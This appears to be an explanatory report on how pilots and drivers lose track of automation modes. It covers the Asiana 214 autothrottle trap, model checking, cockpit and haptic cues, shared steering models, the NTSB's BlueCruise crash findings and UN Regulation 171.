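Moving the levers changed the autothrottle's mode to HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them and does not control the speed. The annunciator displayed the new mode, but none of the three pilots noticed. The flying pilot believed the autothrottle would maintain the speed. The 777 also has a function that adds thrust when the speed gets too low, but it does not work in HOLD.

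At 500 feet, the cockpit indications were mixed. The speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, and the aircraft was only slightly above its proper path. But the thrust levers were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. The speed kept falling, and at about 200 feet the crew recognised that they were low and slow. They did not begin a go-around until they were below 100 feet, which was too late to climb away. The aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

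Two actions in the accident had indirect effects. Selecting an altitude for a later phase of the flight determined what the flight level change button did, and moving the thrust levers by hand, which seemed only to reduce thrust, also removed the speed protection. The 777's thrust levers normally move with the autothrottle, but here they stayed still, as designed for HOLD mode. A pilot who knew the autothrottle was in HOLD would have understood from the still levers that the speed had to be controlled by hand.

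The mode change explains why the engines stayed at idle, but not why three pilots overlooked the falling airspeed on their main displays. The NTSB thought the likely reasons were the crew's expectations, high workload, fatigue and reliance on the automation. Its finding of probable cause included the flying pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, as well as the crew's handling of the descent, poor monitoring of speed and late go-around. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot and their inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training.

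### Searching for traps with software

Asiana's crew discovered the trap in flight. Model checking, a software engineering technique, can find some traps of this kind while the system is still being designed. An analyst describes the system as states and transitions, like the cruise-control diagram, and writes down a property it should always have. A program then explores every state the model can reach and, if the property fails, produces a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

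For the cruise control, a useful property would be that any two states that look the same to the driver also respond in the same way to the same action. The program would find that the property fails and return two sequences:

- Switch on, accelerate to 60 mph, lift the foot: the car slows past 40 mph.
- Switch on, set 40 mph, accelerate to 60 mph, lift the foot: the car holds 40 mph.

Five states are few enough to check by hand, but an airliner has many more. Boeing researchers estimated in 2004 that a typical transport aircraft has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical path. If 5 were for thrust, 8 for direction and 12 for vertical path, and all combinations were possible, there would be 5 × 8 × 12 = 480. Including the modes armed to take over later and the selected speeds and altitudes, there are far more combinations than pilots could try in a simulator.

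In the late 1990s, NASA's Langley Research Center and the avionics company Rockwell Collins began testing a simplified model of a regional jet's autoflight logic. They used model checking and theorem proving, which derives a system's properties by logical steps. Rosenkrans reports that the analysis was only partial, but it found hidden modes, surprising ways to enter and leave unusual modes, pilot inputs that had no effect, unintended side effects and missing information about the current mode.

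The check is only as reliable as the model and the properties it tests. If the model omits the effect of turbulence on the autopilot, the program cannot find the mode change that sent the 737-700 off course. The check also doesn't show which awkward sequences pilots are likely to follow. A design may contain hundreds, most of which no crew will ever follow.

A more basic limitation is that the property used for the cruise control assumes that people see whatever the display shows. On Asiana 214, the annunciator distinguished HOLD from the modes that control speed, so the design would have passed that check. An analyst could have found the trap by checking whether the system protects the speed whenever the autothrottle is on, but only after realising that pilots might rely on that protection. Analysts can also model what pilots believe about the system and search for cases where it behaves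 differently, but they need evidence of what pilots actually believe.

### Poor displays or mistaken beliefs?

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain why automation that was working properly had done something unexpected. They analysed 178 questionnaires. All the pilots received a take-off scenario, and half received each of four other scenarios.

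| Surprise | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| Aircraft flies through the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot selects a lower altitude | 49% |
| Aircraft does not turn when the pilot selects a heading just after take-off | 48% |
| Aircraft does not follow the approach to a newly entered runway | 29% |
| Programmed descent misses a required altitude | 21% |

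The pilots had no cockpit displays, so the test measured only their knowledge. They best explained the overshoot at the radio beam, a problem a pilot would also face when flying by hand, and did worst when the answer depended on how the flight computer stored and used its data. Neither flying experience nor experience with automation predicted how well they did, and the source of their training made no clear difference. Mauro and colleagues concluded that current training does not reliably give pilots a deep understanding of the automation. They recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, which data it uses, what its targets are, and what happens when it reaches or misses them.

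Mumaw's account of training at the time supports this diagnosis. Pilots learned how to operate the modes but learned much less about why they existed and when to use them. Airlines expected them to learn the rest on the job. Sarter and Woods also found that some pilots had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One said after the simulator test, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Other evidence suggests that supervisors lose track of the mode because of the displays. In the cruise-control example, the driver could not have told the two states apart by looking, however well they knew the system. Pilots who miss a highlighted mode change cannot apply what they know about the new mode. Some of Sarter and Woods's participants could recite the relevant facts but failed to use them in flight, which suggests that the cockpit gave no cue at the right moment.

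The two explanations are hard to separate because each problem makes the other worse. Pilots who misunderstand the system do not know when to check the annunciator, and a display that hides why the system acts as it does makes it hard for them to correct the misunderstanding through experience. Even the results from Mauro and colleagues fit both explanations, since pilots did worst at explaining the two scenarios in which the cockpit hides the relevant data. An experiment that gave pilots clearer displays, better training, both or neither would show how much each problem contributes.

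For some traps, it is clear whether changing the display or training pilots would help more. If two states look the same, the display has to change. If the display names the mode but the name means little to the pilot, as with HOLD, training can help, and so might a clearer name. Woods and Sarter doubted that telling pilots to watch the annunciator more closely would solve the problem, or that minor changes to the annunciator would help much. They wanted displays that show what the automation will do next. New cues for mode changes might also help.

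Designers can also reduce the number of modes. Woods and Sarter point out that even the modes some pilots and airlines don't use remain available and add to the complexity. By 2008, Boeing researchers had presented a concept for an autoflight system with seven modes covering everything from taxiing to landing. Its displays would describe the flight path directly, with words such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", so pilots would no longer have to memorise separate rules for each mode.

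## Which cues make automated changes easier to notice?

A mode annunciator helps only pilots who look at it and know what the mode's name implies. Other cues can reach a pilot who is looking elsewhere, or explain more to one who is looking. A cue may convey that something has changed, what has changed, why, or what to do about it, but a cue that does one of these well may be useless for the others. In the experiments below, pilots monitored a machine, and in some they also flew.

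### Vibrations and lights

In 1999, Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested whether a vibration on the wrist could alert pilots to mode changes they had not commanded. Twenty-one flight instructors flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), a third had only the visual display, a third only the vibration, and a third both. Pilots with only the display noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all. Pilots who felt the vibration usually responded about a second sooner, and in one case after two seconds instead of five.

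Pilots could also tell two kinds of mode change apart by whether they felt the vibration on the inner or outer wrist. They confused the two in only seven of 168 changes, according to Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*. The vibration's advantage over visual cues was greatest when pilots were busiest. Pilots who received the vibration followed the flight path and spotted other aircraft as well as those who did not.

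In *Peripheral visual feedback*, Nikolic and Sarter (2001) tested two cues at the edge of the pilot's vision, a more conspicuous annunciator and a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors. The colour of each cue showed which kind of change had occurred. Both cues helped pilots detect more changes and respond faster, and neither disrupted other visual tasks more than the ordinary annunciator did. Pilots misidentified only one of 576 changes, but under the heaviest workload they still missed a considerable number. Sarter cites a follow-up experiment that suggests they missed changes because a light that comes on is harder to notice against a moving background of similar colours, which is typical of modern cockpit displays.

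So pilots were less likely to miss the vibration and less likely to misread the colours. This comparison is rough, because the results come from separate experiments and Sklar and Sarter's groups had only seven pilots each. The participants were also asked to detect mode changes, which probably made them more alert than airline crews.

Pilots sometimes missed vibration cues on the wrist when they were using that arm, for example to move the controls, and other cockpit vibrations might mask the cues. A wrist cue may therefore work better for a pilot monitoring an autopilot than for one flying by hand.

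Designers can also put a visual cue where pilots already look. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) pooled 35 studies of rare events in realistic simulators and found that how often pilots missed an event depended strongly on its location and whether they expected it. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot’s Monitoring Performance* (2019) tested a green border that appeared around the airspeed, altitude or heading figure when a mode change affected it. The 20 participants' gaze, pupil size and reported mental demand differed between this display and a conventional one. These differences suggest that the border made monitoring easier, but they do not show how many mode changes people would otherwise have missed.

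### Forces at the limits of flight

Many fly-by-wire aircraft have flight-envelope protection, in which computers limit the pilot's commands to keep the aircraft from stalling, flying too fast or overloading its structure. On an Airbus, the passive stick feels the same whether or not the computers are overruling the pilot. It also feels the same after a failure removes part of the protection, as happened on Air France 447 when the aircraft lost its airspeed data.

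Researchers at Delft University of Technology therefore tested sticks that let pilots feel these limits. Van Baelen (2020), in *Haptic feedback for flight envelope protection*, describes four simulator experiments:

| Cue | Pilots | What it conveyed | Effect on flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force pulse, stiffer stick, shaking and stick movement | 11 Airbus pilots | A limit is near | None significant |
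| Forces on the stick, with a display explaining them | 16 Airbus pilots | Why the stick is pushing | None significant from the display |
| Vibrations with a direction | 24 private pilots | A limit is near, and which way to move the stick | None on average |
| Stick that stiffens and moves towards a safe position | 24 private pilots, half with the cue | What to do | Better safety margins from the first flight |

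In the first experiment, the professional pilots said the forces increased their awareness, but they flew no better. They could not always tell why the stick was pushing or which way the pulse was directing them. The explanatory display in the second experiment helped pilots understand the forces but did not measurably improve their flying either. Both groups were small, and professional pilots tend to stay away from the limits, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

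Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2020), in *Using Asymmetric Vibrations for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection*, report the third experiment in detail. The vibration had a sawtooth shape, rising and falling at different speeds, so that the stick seemed to nudge the hand in one direction. The researchers had first measured the weakest vibration whose direction people could identify, 0.094 newton metres, and tripled it for use in flight. The cue began when the aircraft reached the point where the protection becomes active. It then repeated every second and grew stronger as the aircraft approached the final limit:

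I = 0.282 × (1 + 2x)

where I is the strength in newton metres and x is the fraction of the remaining margin that the aircraft has used. Halfway to the limit, the strength was 0.564, and at the limit it was 0.846.

The pilots, who had an average of 321 flying hours, flew a hilly course marked by squares in the sky. On one hill they met windshear, in this case a downdraft that pushed the aircraft down. To lose as little height as possible, they had to fly close to the stalling angle without exceeding it. Each pilot flew the course four times with the vibrations and four times without, and half the pilots began with the vibrations.

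Averaged over four flights, the vibrations made no difference to the height lost, the time spent beyond the maximum angle, workload or reported awareness. Pilots improved so much over the first four flights, with or without the vibrations, that practice may have hidden any effect. Those who began with the vibrations seemed to learn faster. By the fourth flight, at least half of them stayed within the maximum angle, while at least half of the others exceeded it. Van Baelen and colleagues see a potential benefit for training, but the group difference on that flight was not statistically significant.

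The pilots' opinions of the vibrations were more favourable than their results. Twenty-one of the 24 thought the vibrations would make an aircraft safer, but their other answers depended on the order of the flights. Eleven of the twelve who first flew without the vibrations preferred to have them, compared with six of the twelve who first flew with them. Most of the first group also thought the vibrations reduced their workload, while most of the second thought they increased it. Preference alone is therefore weak evidence that a cue works, because people may credit the cue with improvements that came from practice.

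The moving stick in the fourth experiment produced the opposite pattern. From their first flight, pilots who had it kept better safety margins than pilots with no cue, although the difference fell just short of significance. Their ratings of awareness did not change significantly, and they did worse when the researchers removed the cue.

Van Baelen infers from the better margins that pilots had become more aware of the limits. But pilots can follow a stick to a safe position without knowing where the limit is, which could also explain why they did worse without the cue. Pausing the simulation to ask them how close they were to the limit would help distinguish awareness from following the stick, as the German helicopter researchers did for control inputs. The difference matters in a failure like the one on Air France 447, because the stick needs reliable speed data to calculate its guidance.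 Pilots who depend on that guidance could lose it along with the automatic protection.

### Displays that state the goal

Forces and vibrations can guide a pilot's hand, but they convey little about why the automation is changing the flight path. A display can give the reason by showing the automation's goal instead of its control method.

In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (1998), Feary, McCrobie and colleagues tested a display for the MD-11 airliner that named what the aircraft was doing. During a descent, the ordinary annunciator could show "PITCH" and "IDLE", meaning that the aircraft controlled its speed with the angle of its nose while the engines idled. It showed the same two words for more than three different behaviours. In one, the aircraft had started down late and was descending at higher speed to get back to its planned path. In another, the planned path was too steep,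 so the aircraft held its speed until the path became shallower. The new display labelled the first "LATE DESCENT" and the second "DESCENT OVERSPEED".

Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots took part. One group had the new display and up to two hours of training on vertical navigation, another had the same training but the ordinary display, and the third had neither the new display nor the training. The researchers stopped a simulated flight from Portland to Seattle at eight points and asked the pilots what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next.

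| Task | New display and training | Training only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what the annunciator will show next | 91% | 86% | 79% |
| Name the aircraft's current behaviour | 83% | 70% | 60% |
| Identify current behaviour and targets (overall score) | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Predict next behaviour and targets (overall score) | 83% | 77% | 79% |

Pilots with the new display predicted what the annunciator would show next significantly better than either of the other groups, even though they had the least experience on the MD-11. They averaged 604 hours, compared with 1,022 for the group with training only and 1,672 for the group with neither the display nor training.

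However, part of the gain may come from the scoring. Pilots with the new display had to predict one behaviour name, which counted twice, while the others had to predict two modes. The advantage was smaller in the overall score for the next behaviour and targets, where all groups answered the same questions. The simulation was also paused while pilots answered, and the instruments stayed visible. The experiment therefore shows that pilots with the new display understood the automation better when asked about it, but not that they would notice a change while busy or fly more safely.

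*Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (Mumaw, 2021) proposes adding an "interpreter" display that shows in simple graphics what the autoflight system is doing and will do next. Researchers at NASA and the University of Iowa helped with the prototype and its testing, but Mumaw describes the testing only as initial evaluation. There is much less evidence for the interpreter display than for the MD-11 annunciator.

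Mumaw calls the display a "Plan B" because manufacturers have rarely adopted better designs. He argues that several earlier redesigns reduced pilots' confusion and errors, yet the newest airliners have changed little. A new interface adds certification risk and training costs, and may prevent pilots from flying old and new versions of an aircraft under the same qualification. An extra display could avoid some of these obstacles because airlines could add it to existing cockpits. But it would also give pilots another place to look, which is a drawback if they are already too busy to check the annunciator.

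### Missed and unwanted alerts

People absorbed in a demanding task can also miss a loud alarm that they would otherwise hear easily, an effect called inattentional deafness. It may have contributed to the incident near Sumburgh, where the Saab 2000's commander remembered none of the cautions, even though a chime had accompanied them.

Touch cues might help in such conditions, as they did for the busiest pilots in Sklar and Sarter's study, but the mode changes in that study did not coincide with an emergency like this. The best combination of sound and sight may also depend on workload. *Effects of Temporal Characteristics on Pilots Perceiving Audiovisual Warning Signals* compared sounds, visual signals and combinations of the two with different timings. When the visual task was demanding, a sound alone, or a sound and a visual signal presented slightly apart, directed attention most strongly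 to the right place.

Cues can also interfere with one another. Sarter notes that when people expect a signal through one sense, they detect it faster through that sense but are worse at detecting signals through others. If most cockpit alerts are sounds, pilots may be slower to notice an occasional vibration. One of the Delft pilots found the combination of vibrations, sounds and displays to be too much information. Another had stopped looking at the instruments and reacted to the vibrations while looking outside, which could help in windshear but be dangerous if the cue were wrong.

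Frequent alerts create another problem, because most mode changes are normal. Suppose a flight has 20 mode changes, and one change in 1,000 is unexpected and needs correcting. A device that vibrated at every change would signal a problem only once in 50 flights, so pilots would have good reason to start ignoring it. Limiting the vibration to changes the crew did not command would help, although many of those are routine too. An alert that detected conflicts between the new mode and the cleared flight path would be more useful, but it could miss problems its designers had not foreseen.

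Sarter describes a partial remedy called a likelihood alarm, which indicates whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Under high workload, it is better than an on/off alarm at helping operators decide whether to interrupt what they are doing.

Force cues on a stick need particular care because pilots feel them with the same hand that controls the aircraft. Qi, Whidborne and Lu (2026), in *A review of active inceptor systems technology*, warn that overly aggressive cues can confuse pilots, reduce their trust in the system and make pilot and aircraft more likely to work against each other. If the force lags behind the pilot's input, the pilot may chase the stick. They advise designers to avoid hard stops where possible, so that pilots can still push through the resistance in an emergency.

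Pilots also have to learn what a force on the stick means, because it could come from a colleague, the autopilot or the flight-envelope protection, and the right response may differ for each. The Delft pilots had a demonstration of the vibrations before their flights, but eight of the 24 agreed at least slightly that the cue required a lot of training. An aircraft that used the same stick for several purposes would probably require more training.

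### Callouts and training

A callout needs no new equipment. It can inform a colleague who missed a mode change and remind both pilots to look at the annunciator, but only if one of them has already noticed the change. This may partly explain why research on required callouts has produced mixed results. The FAA asked ACT ARC, its advisory committee on airline training, to weigh spoken against silent confirmation of each mode change.

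Callouts may be more useful if a pilot says which mode they expect next, because the other pilot can then compare that expectation with the display. This requires pilots to anticipate mode changes, a skill that ACT ARC has recommended including in training. Its proposed standard would require pilots to show that they can select, interpret and anticipate the normal modes and respond correctly to unexpected ones.

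### Regulators' requirements in 2025 and 2026

US rules for airliners require the autopilot's displays to show the current mode, any armed modes, and changes between modes. The position of a switch does not count as an indication. Separate rules require the equipment to behave predictably and manufacturers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. Warnings and cautions must also reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and touch, but a routine mode change is normally neither, so text on a display can be enough. The rules do not require a display of the automation's goal or predicted path.

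*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* goes further, recommending better training and procedures in the near term, and future equipment with fewer, simpler modes and better feedback when the mode changes. Qi and colleagues found in 2026 that existing certification standards and advisory material offered a foundation for sticks that give force feedback, but did not yet address them specifically.

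## Can drivers tell what an assisted car is doing?

Many cars can now steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road. SAE calls this Level 2, or partial automation. The driver remains responsible for spotting hazards and failures, but usually has no special training and no second person to help monitor the car.

### Two torques on one wheel

In haptic shared steering, the driver and a motor both apply torque, or turning force, to the same wheel. Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi (2020), in *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm*, model each party as pulling the wheel towards an intended angle through something like a spring. When the wheel is steady, the torques balance:

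K_H (θ_H − θ) + K_A (θ_A − θ) + τ = 0

Here θ is the wheel's angle, θ_H and θ_A are the angles the human and the automation are aiming for, and τ is the torque from the road. K_H and K_A are the stiffnesses of the two springs. Solving for the wheel's angle gives:

θ = (K_H θ_H + K_A θ_A + τ) / (K_H + K_A)

Without any torque from the road, the wheel settles at an average of the two intended angles, weighted by stiffness. Suppose the driver wants 20 degrees right, the automation is set to 10 degrees left, and the driver's stiffness is 1 newton metre per radian:

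| Automation's stiffness | Where the wheel settles | Torque the driver feels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10° right | 0.17 N m |
| 1 | 5° right | 0.26 N m |
| 2 | Straight ahead | 0.35 N m |

Stiffer automation therefore takes more control but also makes the disagreement easier for the driver to feel. Drivers can stiffen their arms by tensing opposing muscles, or relax them. If the driver's stiffness drops to 0.05, as it does at times in Izadi and colleagues' simulations, and the automation's is 1, the wheel settles at 8.6 degrees left, almost where the automation is steering. The driver feels a torque of only 0.025 newton metres, so a relaxed driver has to learn what the automation is doing mainly from the wheel's movement.

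With fixed stiffness, the driver's and the automation's steering commands cancelled out in the simulations and the wheel stayed almost straight, which may be the worst outcome if there is an obstacle ahead. Izadi and colleagues proposed automation that lowers its stiffness when the two commands disagree, and this greatly reduced the conflict. But they simulated the driver too, and assumed that the automation knew the driver's intended angle and stiffness. A real car would have to estimate these, for instance from grip force.

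Varying the stiffness also makes the torque harder to interpret. A torque of 0.26 newton metres means the automation's target is 15 degrees away if the stiffness is 1, but 30 degrees away if the stiffness is 0.5. Drivers who don't know the stiffness would have difficulty inferring the target from the torque, as would any supervisor trying to infer a controller's goal without knowing its gain.

### Assistance that gives way

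A lane-keeping system should resist drift out of the lane but not a deliberate lane change. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, tried to distinguish the two by multiplying the driver's torque and the system's torque each by the car's sideways speed. The product is positive if the torque acts in the direction of the car's sideways movement and negative if it opposes that movement. If the driver's product is positive and the system's is negative over a short period, the driver is steering against the assistance.

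When the driver resisted, the system weakened its steering torque. Once the torque had fallen to 30% of its normal strength, the system interpreted the resistance as an intention to change lanes and made the neighbouring lane its new target. In a desktop simulator, participants drove at a fixed 60 km/h and overtook slower cars. The method allowed smooth lane changes and significantly improved lane keeping, without significantly affecting the driver's torque or the wheel angle. These measurements don't show whether drivers understood what the assistance was doing.

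The system also has an attribution problem like the one pilots face. When the assistance is leading, its sensor can't distinguish a driver who is letting the wheel guide their hands from one who is trying to resist. That would require measuring the torque from the driver's muscles, which is hard to do.

Mbanisi, Kimpara and colleagues (2022), in *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems*, used a computer model of a driver's body to study disagreement between driver and assistance. The simulated driver overtook another car with either tense or relaxed arms. The assistance had the same plan as the driver, a different manoeuvre, or a different path through the same manoeuvre. Agreement improved the driving and reduced the driver's effort, while conflict led to unsafe manoeuvres and more effort. Real drivers might give way sooner than the simulated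 one or resist more strongly, so the study is better evidence that conflict is risky than of how often it would end badly.

### Detecting failures by feel

In driving simulators, continuous guidance through the steering wheel or accelerator has helped people follow a path more accurately and with less mental workload. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) also cites experiments in which this guidance outperformed switching between manual and automatic control and reduced distraction from a second task.

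Those benefits come from guidance that works. Drivers who feel the torque may notice sooner when the guidance is wrong, or they may come to rely on it. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate whether sharing the wheel avoids the usual pitfalls of automation, including loss of mode awareness. The alternative is traded control, in which the person and the automation take turns.

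The spring model shows why both views are plausible. Suppose the driver and the automation are both holding the wheel at the right angle for a bend, while the road pushes it back towards the centre. The wheel's error is the road's torque divided by the combined stiffness. If the assistance stops without warning, only the driver's stiffness remains:

- With both stiffnesses at 1, the error doubles.
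- With the driver's at 0.05 and the automation's at 1, the error becomes 21 times as large.

This assumes the road's torque stays the same and the driver has not yet reacted. Drivers who have relaxed because the assistance works well get the largest movement as a cue, but they also have the most to correct. A driver with a firmer grip would feel a smaller change in load and have more time to react.

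If the assistance keeps working but drifts towards the wrong path, a driver holding the wheel firmly feels a steady push, but one with relaxed hands lets them move with the wheel. The push may also feel like a crosswind or a sloping road. To test whether feeling the torque helps overall, an experiment would have to let drivers get used to reliable assistance, make it stop or drift without warning, and compare drivers who could feel its torque with those who could not.

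### A turning wheel or a still one

In a car with mechanical steering, the steering wheel turns with the front wheels whether the driver or the automation is steering. Steer-by-wire removes the mechanical connection, as fly-by-wire did in aircraft, so designers can choose whether the steering wheel moves when the automation steers.

Wang and colleagues describe a form of shared control in which the computer combines the two commands after the steering wheel, so the driver does not feel the automation's contribution. In its simplest form, the command to the car is:

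u = λ u_H + (1 − λ) u_A

where λ is the driver's share of control. If the driver steers 10 degrees right, the automation steers 10 degrees left and λ is 0.3, the car receives a command of 4 degrees left. It turns the opposite way from the steering wheel, and nothing in the driver's hands explains why. Airbus sticks combine the pilots' inputs in a similar way, but an Airbus pilot at least gets a "DUAL INPUT" alert.

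If the steering wheel stays still during fully automatic steering, it will be in the wrong position when the driver takes over in a bend. If the bend needs 30 degrees of steering but the wheel is at zero, a car that immediately follows the wheel will straighten out and leave its lane. To prevent this, the system has to turn the wheel to 30 degrees before the handover, or treat its current position as 30 degrees and gradually remove the difference. A wheel that turns throughout automatic steering is already in the right position, which is one reason Boeing gives for moving its aircraft's controls during automatic flight.

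Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues also note, in *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, that drivers taking over from highly automated cars in earlier studies needed time to stabilise the vehicle. Those studies returned control instantaneously, which may have contributed to the delay. Van Dintel and colleagues compared an instantaneous switch with a transition in which driver and automation share the wheel. In the spring model, a shared transition would mean lowering the automation's stiffness over several seconds so that the driver could take up the load gradually.

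A turning wheel might also help drivers notice errors before they take over, as the moving column seemed to help pilots who held it in the Delft icing experiment. If so, the wheel would help much less in hands-free driving, when drivers can only see it move.

### Two crashes with hands-free assistance

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 that provide the clearest recent evidence on what drivers expect of partial automation. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, on a highway at night. In San Antonio, it hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed the other driver. In Philadelphia, it hit one of two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and the drivers of both stationary cars died. Investigators found no record of braking or steering by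 the Mach-E or its driver before either impact.

The assistance was on, so the main question is which hazards the drivers thought it would handle. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors might mistake a sign or bridge for a stationary car and make the vehicle brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention this limit.

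Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, works up to the car's top speed. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such systems to detect a stationary car with enough certainty to brake in conditions like these. A driver who had often felt the car slow behind moving traffic had little reason to doubt that it would also slow for a stopped car.

To the driver, this resembles a silent failure, although the cruise control was working as designed. Nothing changes when the car fails to respond, so the driver has to notice that it hasn't started braking as expected. In San Antonio, the car ahead swerved out of the lane moments before the crash, but the Ford driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. The NTSB linked the distraction in both crashes to overreliance on the assistance.

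The crashes do not show how often drivers miss such failures, because drivers who brake in time do not crash and so are not investigated. The Philadelphia driver might have crashed even without assistance. The San Antonio crash is better evidence of overreliance, because investigators did not find that the driver was impaired.

Ford's system used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road. It issued an alert if the driver looked away continuously for more than five seconds, in which time a car at the speed of the San Antonio crash travels 167 metres. But a brief glance at the road restarted the count. If a half-second glance were enough, a driver could look at a screen for 4.5 seconds out of every five without getting an alert. The system also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

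Ford said the investigation found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. That is consistent with the NTSB's findings, which are mainly criticisms of the design.

### Confusion over the mode

BlueCruise has a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways and a mode that requires hands on the wheel. The instrument panel shows a different icon for each. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the system automatically switches to hands-on mode. Accelerating past that speed therefore also means the driver must hold the wheel, much as pulling back the thrust levers on Asiana 214 also removed the speed protection.

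In the hands-required mode, the first warning appears after 15 seconds without torque on the wheel. At 80 mph, a driver who overlooks the new icon could travel more than 500 metres before seeing this warning. The consequences may be small if the driver is watching the road, because the car still steers and controls its speed. The NTSB does not attribute either crash to a driver confusing the two modes.

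Drivers might also believe that the assistance is on when it is off. Crash investigators would find this hard to detect, since a car that drifts out of its lane while the driver waits for it to steer looks much like one with an inattentive driver. They would need to know whether the driver had tried to activate the assistance and what the display showed. US rules did not require cars to record such data. The NTSB recommended that they should, and its list of data to record includes refused activations, alerts and periods of use.

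### What UN Regulation 171 requires

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets rules in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) for systems that assist with both steering and speed, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The regulation's original version took effect on 22 September 2024.

It distinguishes a system that is active from one in stand-by, which is switched on but not controlling the car. The car must show which state the system is in and tell the driver about manoeuvres, detected failures and any limits the system has reached or is approaching. Drivers must not be led by the displays to confuse the system with others, and they must be able to tell it apart from any fully automated driving system in the same car. When the driver switches the assistance off, the car must not switch to another system that continuously steers or controls speed. This rules out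 a partial disconnection like the one that confused crews on older 737s.

The driver's input always has priority, but the assistance may stay active during an override. What happens next depends on which control the driver used:

| Driver's action | Immediate effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Overrides speed control | Speed control stays off until the driver takes a separate action |
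| Accelerates harder than the system | Overrides speed control | Speed control resumes, up to the current maximum speed |
| Steers | Overrides steering assistance with no more than 50 N of effort | No specific rule for resuming |

Fifty newtons is roughly the weight of 5 kg and less than half the force that FAA guidance considers enough to disconnect an autopilot outside the approach. In the spring model, the automation's torque keeps growing as the driver turns the wheel away from its target. To stay within 50 N, a real system has to limit that torque or give way.

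The accelerator rule keeps the behaviour that surprised Degani on the exit ramp, where his cruise control resumed after he lifted his foot, but the car must now show that the assistance is active. The braking rule could also surprise drivers, because braking turns off only speed control. A driver who still feels the car steering might assume that it is also controlling its speed.

Under the original text, silent failures should be rare when the system can detect the problem, because it must then inform the driver and, if it is safe, reduce its assistance gradually. If the system reaches one of its limits and starts to cross a lane marking without the driver steering, it must avoid a sudden loss of support and give both a visual warning and a sound or haptic cue. But manufacturers may leave some limits undetectable if they can justify to the approval authority that this is safe, and drivers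 would get no warning when the system reaches those limits.

The car must also monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, the latest permitted times after a driver looks away are:

| Response | Time since looking away | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 s | 167 m |
| Stronger request, with a sound or haptic cue | 8 s | 267 m |
| Instruction to take control | 13 s | 433 m |
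| Start of an automatic safe stop | 18 s | 600 m |

The first limit is no stricter than Ford's, but manufacturers must also deal with drivers who repeatedly glance away. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away, although the driver may have to look there to check the mode. A quick look will not trigger a request, but the rule gives designers a reason to signal important changes with sounds, touch or a display nearer the road.

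Later amendments allow the assistance to do more. UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) summarises the first series, which covers manoeuvres that the system starts itself and lets some systems omit requests to put hands on the wheel. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of a second series. According to the ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), this series allows the system to start manoeuvres such as overtaking while the driver's hands are off the wheel on motorways, but requires hands on the wheel elsewhere.

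The ETSC, a European road safety group, argues that looking at the road does not prove a driver is paying attention. The original regulation also states that monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged. Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but worried that the assistance was becoming too similar to automated driving. UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) records that when China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier rules, the chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added uses and were not meant to correct safety deficiencies. That reply provides no evidence that drivers supervise well under the amended rules.

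### Differences from the cockpit

One danger of opposing an autopilot is that trim can build up out of sight. This kind of problem should be less common in cars. A motor acting on a mechanically connected steering wheel has no second way to control the car, as an autopilot does with trim, and the driver can feel the motor's full opposition. Steer-by-wire could create the same danger if the computer adds its own steering after receiving the driver's input.

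Like pilots, drivers probably tend to discover a problem from the vehicle's behaviour, because they need to watch the road and have fewer chances than pilots to check a display. This works if the car visibly starts to drift, but not if the first sign is that it has failed to brake.

Aviation's remedies depend heavily on training, and drivers may get none. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to provide free, understandable information about modes, limits and overrides, but states that it cannot ensure that drivers read or understand this information. Drivers also have no equivalent of a monitoring pilot to ask them whether the assistance is really on. A camera can prompt the driver to look up but cannot check whether the driver understands the mode.

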